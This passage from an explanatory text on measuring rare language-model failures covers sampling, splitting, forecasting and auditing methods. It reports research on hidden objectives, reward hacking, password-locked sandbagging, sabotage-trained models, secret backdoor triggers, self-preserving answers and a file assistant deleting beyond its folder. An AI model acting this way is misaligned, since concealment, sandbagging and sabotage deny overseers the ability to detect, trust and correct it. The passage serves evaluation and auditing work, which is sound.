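After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues mix the result with the original distribution, so that at least one problem in ten comes from the original. This keeps every weight at 10 or below and limits the damage if G has missed a kind of failure.

In the best case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 attempts per problem, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. On the same template, it needed 2.75 times fewer runs with 8 attempts and saved practically none with 4. Across the 17 pairs of model and template with the most attempts, the median saving was a factor of about 4.6. More attempts help because taking the majority answer removes random slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently. But it also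 changes the system under test, since someone who asks a question once doesn't get the majority answer of 16 attempts.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001%. The rates that Kim and colleagues could measure precisely were higher. On one template they ranged from 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b to 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although both models would look nearly perfect on standard benchmarks. For some other pairs of model and template, the researchers saw no failures in a million runs and could report only an upper limit of 0.00053%, the same limit plain sampling would give. The method uses observed failures to update G, so a round without failures leaves G unchanged.

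### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A tester who can't find failures can look for near misses. For example, if a radiation shield has five layers that each let through one particle in ten, one particle in 100,000 gets through all five. A physicist can simulate 1,000 particles, about 100 of which pass the first layer, and replace each of those with ten copies that have a tenth of its weight. That gives about 1,000 particles to send into the second layer, and so on. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described this method, called splitting, in 1951 and credited it to John von Neumann.

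In general, the tester defines a series of events A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ, where each event can happen only if the one before it does and the last is the failure itself. Then

P(failure) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · … · P(Aₘ | Aₘ₋₁).

For the file assistant, the failure might involve five events: it runs a deletion command, the command takes its path from a variable, the assistant has redefined that variable during the session, the variable points outside the working folder, and the deletion goes through. If each has a probability of 0.1 given the one before, the failure rate is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵.

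With N independent samples at a level of probability 0.1, the squared relative error of that level's estimate is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 · N), or 0.009 for N = 1,000. The errors of five independent levels combine to

√(5 × 0.009) ≈ 0.21.

The tester gets an error of about 21% from 5,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs for the same error. The advantage grows as failures get rarer. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, nine levels and 9,000 runs give an error of 28%, and plain sampling would need more than 12 billion runs to match that.

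In practice, samples are rarely independent. In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck adapted splitting for engineers estimating the probability that a structure will fail. Their method, subset simulation, runs 1,000 random cases, keeps the 100 closest to failure and makes 900 new ones by repeatedly making small changes to those 100. It discards any change that takes a case back below the threshold and accepts the others at rates that preserve the reference distribution. The new cases resemble the ones they came from. If each later set of 1,000 is therefore worth only 250 independent samples, the relative error in the example rises from 21% to 39%.

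A worse problem arises when a system can fail in several unrelated ways. If only one of them produces near misses at the first level, all the later samples may descend from that one. The estimate then leaves out the other kinds of failure, and the similarity of the samples makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

### Prompts that cause endless replies

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to language models with a method called RareTrap. Subset simulation needs inputs that a program can change slightly, but text doesn't vary smoothly. RareTrap therefore starts from 200 random numbers and uses a second, usually small language model (the helper) to convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens. A small change in the numbers may alter a few of the tokens or none.

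The researchers tested 10 open-weight models for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and for replies that repeat themselves almost entirely. They also tested two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for long replies only. Some of their estimates for replies of 20,000 tokens were:

| Tested model | Helper | Estimated probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 200 |
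| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | the tested model itself | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.013 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00034 | 3,700 |

A tester would expect only about one such reply from Claude in 3,700 plain runs, so splitting is useful here. Splitting needs only the model's replies, not its weights. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, however, the behaviour was so common that the first 200 random prompts were enough.

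These probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, not to ordinary use. Users don't type prompts of 40 randomly chosen tokens, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. The two rows for Nemotron-Nano differ by a factor of 59, although the tested model is the same, because changing the helper changes the prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer could use them to check whether an update makes endless replies rarer under the same distribution, but not to predict computing costs in deployment.

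To check the method, the researchers compared it with plain sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons. Their lowest estimate for any model is about 2 in 10,000, so the study does not show that the method works at 1 in 100,000 or below. They also warn that estimates may be biased when many replies have exactly the same length, because a threshold then can't separate the top 10%.

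### Copying partial replies

A tester can also apply splitting while the model is writing a reply, to estimate q(x), the probability of failure on a fixed prompt x. Weighted ensemble sampling, which Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, works this way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to text.

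Suppose the model has begun 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and the tester pauses them after a few tokens. Two look suspicious and 98 look harmless. The tester replaces them with 50 copies drawn from the suspicious group, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and 50 from the harmless group, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. The model then continues all 100 as usual. If 5 of the suspicious copies and none of the others end as failures, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The tester may also regroup and copy the replies again before they finish.

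The estimate is unbiased whatever grouping the tester uses. If a group with total weight W receives n copies, a reply of weight w in that group gets n · w/W of them on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of the reply's copies is w. A bad grouping does make the estimate more variable.

The choice of grouping greatly affects efficiency. Liu and colleagues measured how often a model with 33 million weights, trained on children's stories, continues a certain opening with a toxic story. From a million plain samples, they estimated the probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations for the early part of the story and a toxicity score for the rest, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling with the same number of samples. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random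 grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. The toxicity score gives little guidance early on because the first few words of a story that will turn toxic usually aren't toxic.

A factor of two is much smaller than the factor of more than 400 in the ideal five-level example. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs of 14,336 samples was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability being estimated. With the better groupings, the averages over 40 runs came within 1% to 4% of the reference value. This agreement is partly luck, because a million plain samples contain only about 13 toxic stories at this rate, which gives the reference value an error of about 28%.

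Liu and colleagues also tested larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on harmful requests. The failure probabilities they highlight for Llama were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure fairly easily. Their reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, too few to check an estimate of 10⁻⁵.

Another advantage of weighted ensemble sampling over importance sampling is that testers can redefine a failure after collecting their samples. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story after sampling. Two methods that had learned to produce stories above the old threshold then underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because their samples contained too few of the milder cases. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Weighted ensemble sampling is therefore useful when a developer broadens a safety policy after testing.

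Physicists and chemists have other techniques for rare events that also apply to text. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a children's-story model with only 8 million weights writes text that is very hard to read. They use transition path sampling, which chemists apply to rare changes in molecules. A program cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours difficult text. Umbrella sampling, another method from molecular simulation, combines samples collected with different strengths of this preference and reweights them to recover the model's original probabilities. The researchers chose a tiny model so that they could generate millions of samples, and expect that applying the approach to commercial models will take much more work.

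### Sampling activations instead of text

If a search through text finds no failure, importance sampling returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need an example of the failure. In the most successful one, they ran the network on n random inputs and recorded the last layer's activations, the numbers from which the network computes its scores for the next token. They split each set of activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so about 65,000 runs yield more than 4 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations for which the target token would get the highest score.

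The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but its construction only makes them uncorrelated. In Wu and Hilton's tests, it beat plain sampling but did worse than both importance samplers.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replace the recombination with splitting. They fit a probability distribution to the activations and move samples drawn from it, one level at a time, towards the region where the target token has the highest score. At each level, the samples must bring the target's score closer to the highest score of any other token. Nearness to failure is easy to measure here because the network computes a score for every token.

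They tested this on the same small networks and range of probabilities, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. For the rarest targets, Wu and Hilton's importance samplers often returned zero. Their recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from one target to another.

Which method comes out ahead depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton score an estimate e of a true probability p with the penalty

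p/e − ln(p/e) − 1,

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under this penalty the recombination method beats Parulekar and Liu's. When the penalties are about equal, the new method wins on the one-layer and four-layer networks and ties on the two-layer one. A developer deciding whether to release a model may well prefer the method that errs on the high side.

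The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference answers. Parulekar and Liu object that testers of a real model wouldn't have those answers, and propose a penalty that stays finite.

Parulekar and Liu's method relies on an accurate fitted model of the activations. It treats the activations as independent quantities, each with a wide spread of extreme values, but the real ones may depend on each other. The method may also count combinations of activations that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially on strings of hexadecimal digits, to a poor fit to extreme activation values. More samples would not correct this, because they would come from the same wrong distribution.

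### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a sample of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce an unsafe reply. They measure this probability, q(x), for each prompt in the sample and extrapolate from how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger. A model that refuses a prompt once may comply if asked again, so q(x) can be above zero even when the first reply was safe.

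They give each prompt the score s = −ln(−ln q(x)), which rises as q(x) does, and assume that for high scores

ln P(a random prompt scores above s) = a·s + b,

where a is negative. Extreme value theory gives some support for this, because the highest values from many common distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel pattern, has a tail of this form. Setting the probability to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

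sₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

The formula implies that −ln q for the riskiest prompt falls by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful reply with probability e⁻¹⁶, or one in 9 million, and the worst of 1,000 with probability e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. If the exponent keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts will get a harmful reply with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the worst of 100,000 with probability e⁻², or 13.5%. A tester who had never seen a harmful reply could therefore forecast that some prompt will often produce one. The forecast is sensitive to this factor. If the exponent shrinks by a factor of only 1.5 at each step after 1,000, the probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 2.9% instead of 13.5%.

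For the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating replies.

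The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

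Jones and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with generated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting a reply as a success if it contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts for the worst instruction were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when free to act.

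Some of these results come from commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the sampling studies measured the rarest events only in very small networks. But the forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. A large service handles 2.5 billion messages in a day, so forecasting a day of use from 1,000 test prompts means extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues argue that this only extends the line a little further on a logarithmic plot. That is true if the line stays straight, which no experiment has tested at that scale.

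They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. People who change their prompts after seeing what works break this assumption, as do ordinary users who find new uses for a model.

### Failures with no near misses

Splitting works for a radiation shield because a particle has to pass through the first layer to reach the second. A language model's failures may have no such intermediate stages. For example, someone might tamper with a model's training so that it misbehaves only when an exact, secret phrase of ten tokens appears. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess is right once in 10⁵⁰ tries. If each correct token made the model slightly more likely to misbehave, a search could find the phrase one position at a time, in at most 10 × 100,000 = 1 million tries. But if the model behaves the same with nine correct tokens as with none, the sampler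 can't tell which guesses are closer, and every method that depends on finding the failure estimates its probability as zero.

Accidental failures can have the same form. A project either contains a file named "~" or doesn't, and no other file name brings the assistant closer to deleting the home folder. The tester in the first example could test this case only because someone had already reported it.

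Extrapolating from a sample can still miss rare failures. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that always causes a failure, and the other prompts follow Jones and colleagues' formula perfectly. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the fitted line will match the ordinary prompts well but won't predict the failures caused by the phrase, even though a deployment of a million prompts would include about 20 of them.

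Wu and Hilton give an example where estimation is easy but search is hopeless. The program SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. No known method can find an input that produces a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that string's probability. Making this estimate requires knowing how the program works, without ever seeing it produce the string. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on activations will eventually allow similar estimates for language models. So far, researchers have tested those methods only on networks with up to four layers, with a single token as the target.

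## Targeted tests and what a failed search proves

When a failure is too rare for random sampling to find and has no near misses, a tester can still guess where the system might fail and test it there. Targeted tests cover cases where failure seems likely or harmful, even if those cases are not typical of how the system is used.

Most targeted tests are designed to find failures. One deletion outside the working folder, even in a very unusual session, refutes the claim that the assistant never makes such deletions.

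Testers can also test an abstraction in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. The proof about the file assistant's guard program relied on a world model that left out symbolic links, and one test on a disk with a symbolic link would have exposed the omission. Counterexample-guided refinement automates a related check by replaying each suspected error on the original system.

If the simpler model is a surrogate, any disagreement with its predictions matters, including fewer failures than predicted. The Markov chain fitted to 1,000 sessions predicted a deletion in 2.0% of sessions with ten clean-ups, but the true figure in that example was 0.6%. Only about 2% of ordinary sessions contain that many clean-ups, so random testing would take a long time to reveal the error. If the tester ran 1,000 sessions with ten clean-ups on a random selection of users' computers, the chain would predict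 20 failures and the tester would see about 6.

### How automated auditors write and score tests

Writing targeted tests by hand is slow, so developers now use language models to do much of the work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that does this. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario and the behaviour to look for. A language model called the auditor then plays the user and invents the files and tool results that the tested model (the target) sees. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 standard dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

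According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside Anthropic will see Petri's results as neutral.

Petri explores many behaviours at once. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that measures one behaviour a researcher has already identified. It works in four stages:

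1. A model reads the researcher's description and works out how the behaviour might appear.
2. A model writes scenarios designed to bring it out.
3. A model runs each scenario with the target, playing the user and simulating any tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

The main result is the elicitation rate, which is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

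To check the judges, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with scores from 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that judge and human put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved their correlations. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts for each.

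A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would have a nearly perfect correlation but would put many more transcripts over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human agreed most consistently on the low and high groups.

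Other checks found weaker agreement. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person who didn't know the judges' verdicts reviewed ten audits for each of three judges and agreed with one judge on only 7 of 10. The researchers had deliberately included borderline cases, and they note that such a small check can detect only substantial errors. In early experiments with Petri, Anthropic had the same judge score the same transcripts twice, and the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. When GPT-5 was the judge, it also rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did.

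### Why the share of failed tests is not a failure rate

In the earlier example of importance sampling, the assistant failed 5% of the tests, but its failure rate in use was 1 in 100,000. The tester could calculate the second figure from the first because the example specified how often files named "~" occur in real projects. Nobody knows how often a scenario invented by an auditor model would arise in real use, so nobody can calculate the weights.

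The share of failures also depends on what the auditor knows. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. They tried two auditors on two targets, with about 20 audits for each pair under each condition. With one pair, giving the auditor transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditors only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the increase. With another pair, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The targets were the same models throughout, so their failure rates in use had not changed.

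Anthropic warns that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms but considers comparisons between models generally informative. Comparisons are safer because both models face the same seed instructions, but they can also depend on the set-up. Slater and colleagues tested models for sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, adding the codebase lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's scores and raised Grok 4.5's. The researchers report these differences descriptively, not as separate findings.

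Bloom's elicitation rate has the same limitation. Gupta and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to become increasingly enthusiastic, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The two versions' average scores differed by only 1 point when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, but by about 6 points when other models ran them.

### What a clean search shows

Suppose that a search finds nothing. Let b be the probability, before the search, that the model has a certain kind of defect, and r the probability that the search would find the defect if it existed. If the search never reports a defect that isn't there, Bayes' theorem gives

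P(defect | clean search) = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)].

With b = 0.2 and r = 0.7, this is

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07.

If the search had a 70% chance of finding the defect (r = 0.7), a clean result lowers the probability of a defect from 20% to about 7%. The probability falls only to 18% if that chance was 10%, and to 1.2% if it was 95%. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 50% should still give the defect a probability of 23% after a clean search with r = 0.7.

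A second clean search with the same detection rate would lower the 7% to about 2%, provided that the two searches' chances of missing the defect are independent. If both searches look in the same places for the same signs, the second adds almost no evidence. Even a large search can have a very low detection rate, for example if every session starts from the same disk, which lacks the file that triggers the failure. An attacker who adapts each attempt to the model's last reply may find defects that a fixed search misses.

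The conclusion therefore depends on r, and the number of tests doesn't determine r. Somebody has to measure it.

### Planting defects to measure the search

Programmers have a similar problem when a program passes all their tests, because the tests may be too weak to find its errors. In mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed in 1978, programmers put small errors into copies of the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". They then count how many altered copies fail at least one test. If the tests catch 70 of 100 altered copies, the detection rate for errors of that kind is about 70%.

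Researchers can do the same with a language model by training it to misbehave in a known way and asking someone else to find out how. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

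This happens to match the 70% in the calculation, but ten defects are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. Finding 7 of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% for the true rate. Across that range, a clean search would lower a starting probability of 20% to between 1.6% and 14%.

### Searches for hidden objectives

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

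People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later built an agent to play it. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The last two were essential to winning, and an auditor who can only send prompts has neither. A single run found the objective 13% of the time, partly because the agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. If an auditor initially put the probability of a hidden objective at 20%, one run that found nothing would lower it only to 18%.

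Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Only four independent runs would reach about the same rate if one success were enough, so the agents probably missed some of the same things or lost correct findings when they combined their results. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the success rates.

AuditBench includes many more defects. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, the agent could write up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The run succeeded if any guess was right.

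With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text rather than in the chat format. These figures overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it knew that each model had a planted behaviour and only one of its ten guesses had to be right.

The tools' success rate depended heavily on the training method. It averaged 51.3% across tools when the researchers had planted a behaviour through documents that described it and had used the weaker of two methods to train the model against confessing. It averaged 22.2% when they had used example conversations and the stronger method. A search that found nothing would lower a starting probability of 20% to 11% at the first rate, but only to 16% at the second.

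Success also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When the agent also had summaries of Petri audits, the first figure fell to 37 and the second rose to 41. In the calculation, r is therefore an average over the kinds of defect the model might have, weighted by how probable each is. If a defective model were equally likely to have either of these behaviours, r for chat alone would be 60%. If deferring were nine times as likely, r would be 33%.

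### Searches that also raise false alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent could not wrongly flag a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run largely by the UK's AI Security Institute, that included harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally but had odd behaviours meant to attract suspicion.

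A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

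This result affects the Bayesian calculation, which assumed that the search raises no false alarms. If the search also flags half of all harmless models, then with b = 0.2 and r = 0.7, a clean result lowers the probability of a defect only from 20% to 13%, and a flag raises it only to 26%. Taylor and colleagues stress that their game was too small to estimate such rates.

Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

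Training may also help reveal defects that appear only after a secret phrase. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers brought out planted behaviours without using the triggers, by training a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. They worked in controlled settings and have yet to compare the method with other ways of auditing.

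Auditors did much better when the planted defect was less well hidden. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran a lighter version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

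The automated part of the audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually scored the other two's transcripts correctly, but it then averaged the scores over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, and this hid the evidence. The researcher found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An average is a poor way to summarise a search for a few serious failures.

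### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

The main objection to these experiments is that planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers plant a defect by training a model on a narrow set of examples, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of the network in easily interpreted ways. A defect that arose gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. The detection rate for planted defects would then be too high an estimate for natural ones, and a search that found nothing would be weaker evidence that the model has no defect than the calculation implies.

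There are also reasons to expect the opposite bias. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about it in writing, whereas a model that came to underperform by accident might reveal its reasons. They add that a model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal could be harder to detect if it adapted to attempts to expose it.

Planting a defect carelessly can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined published models with planted behaviours and found that the training had often damaged their general abilities. One group scored 86% as well as the original model in ordinary conversation. The researchers retrained 80 of these models to follow the same hidden rules with less damage. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the hidden rules also tended to become easier to find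 with the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate values into words. These models were small, with about 2 billion weights, and the result is a correlation.

Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model with a planted defect keeps its general abilities and that its text and activations resemble those of the original model. If it fails these checks, researchers can average its weights with the original's, choosing a mixture that keeps the defect but reduces the damage. These steps remove some obvious differences between planted and natural defects, but they can't show that the planted defect is like one that training would produce by accident.

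Another response is to plant defects in many different ways and use the whole range of detection rates. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which of their training methods best represents future models. A cautious developer would use the rate for the group that is hardest to detect, although natural defects could be harder still. A search that misses most planted defects gives little reason for confidence. A high detection rate is less informative, because the search may still miss natural defects.

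The most direct way to check a search is to test whether it would have found natural defects that people discovered later. Williams and colleagues found that a search of simulated replies would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before release. Developers could test their searches in the same way on every serious failure that users report, including the deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests would still leave out any defects that nobody has noticed.

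### Testing at the hardest condition

Engineers can often learn more from a single targeted test because theory predicts which conditions are hardest. A load bends a simple beam most when it is at the middle of the span. If a bridge built on such beams carries the heaviest permitted vehicle at that point without bending too far, engineers don't need to repeat the test with lighter vehicles or in other positions. The same theory shows that a beam is most likely to shear (fail by sliding apart) when the load is near a support, so engineers check that case separately. The validation experiment on the car's suspension likewise included a pothole because the laws of mechanics predict large forces there.

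Nobody has a theory that ranks the inputs to a language model in this way. Slater and colleagues could see that a real codebase might help an auditor elicit misbehaviour, by making any pressure on the target more convincing, or might get in the way, by limiting the scenarios the auditor could invent. Neither argument seemed decisive until they ran the tests. A scenario that looks difficult to a person may also be easy for the model, so passing it does not imply that the model will handle a plain request to clean a folder.

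Theory helps more with the parts of the system that people designed. The designer of the file assistant's sandbox knows that the sandbox has to work out where each path really leads, so symbolic links, files named "~" and a redefined HOME are obvious cases to test. If the sandbox applies the same written rules to every path, a few such tests can support a claim about a vast number of commands.

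## When an attacker chooses the inputs

People who attack a language model look for weak points that its testers missed. Engineers who test a bridge don't face this problem, because drivers aren't trying to make it fail. Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book on control and communication in machines and living things, contains a well-known account of this difference.

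Wiener described disorder as a devil that scientists play against, and asked which of two kinds it was. A Manichaean devil wants to win, so he bluffs, keeps his methods secret and changes them when anyone begins to work them out. An Augustinian devil is only a measure of human weakness. He may be very hard to understand, but once people have understood him, he doesn't change his behaviour to confuse them again.

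Wiener thought that nature was Augustinian, meaning that it is hard to understand but does not deliberately work against us. A physicist can therefore fail many times before an experiment works, and only the success matters. A chess player who makes one mistake may lose to an alert opponent, so the worst move matters more than the best. An average failure rate is a sensible measure when no opponent is looking for mistakes, but when attackers choose the inputs, a developer, like the chess player, may lose because of a single mistake.

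### From one distribution to many

For a physical target, a rate claim concerns one reference distribution D. With q(x) again standing for the probability of failure on input x, the claim is that

p = Σ D(x) · q(x) ≤ ε.

An attacker replaces D with some other distribution A. The claim then has to hold for every distribution the attacker can produce:

Σ A(x) · q(x) ≤ ε for every available A.

An attacker who can submit any input can submit the one with the highest q(x) every time, so the claim requires q(x) ≤ ε for every input. If the model always picks its most probable token, q(x) is either 0 or 1, and the claim means that the failure set is empty.

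A weaker attacker leaves some room for averages. Suppose the attacker can make no input more than M times as likely as it is in ordinary use, so that A(x) ≤ M · D(x) for every x. Then

Σ A(x) · q(x) ≤ Σ M · D(x) · q(x) = M · p.

The failure rate under attack is at most M times the ordinary rate. If the ordinary rate is 10⁻⁹ and M is a million, the bound is 0.001. If M is a billion, the bound is 1, which every system meets, and if M has no limit, there is no bound.

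In the importance sampling example, sessions in projects with a file named "~" gave the file assistant a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. An attacker who gets such a file into half of all projects makes those sessions 5,000 times as common, which also multiplies the failure rate by 5,000, to 5%. A tester who knows only p and M therefore can't improve on the bound, because the attacker may have picked the inputs that fail. A tester who knows more can sometimes find a tighter bound. In the two-state example, an attacker who always forces the assistant into the riskier state has an M of 100, which gives a bound of 19.9%, but the true rate is 10%.

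Because of this bound, even a probability of one in a billion can be worth estimating. Wu and Hilton say they study such estimates because inputs that are very rare in training can become much more likely when conditions change, especially if an attacker chooses the change. But attacks also multiply the number of trials needed. If n random trials produce no failure, the rule of three limits the failure rate under attack to 3M/n. To lower this limit to 0.001 when M is a million, a tester needs 3 billion trials without a failure. Methods for estimating rare failures can reduce that number, but if they miss one kind of failure, M multiplies the resulting error too.

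### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about which distributions to allow for an attacker well before anyone asked the same question about language models. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and acquiring it. A computer model multiplied these probabilities along each possible sequence of events and combined the result with an estimate of harm.

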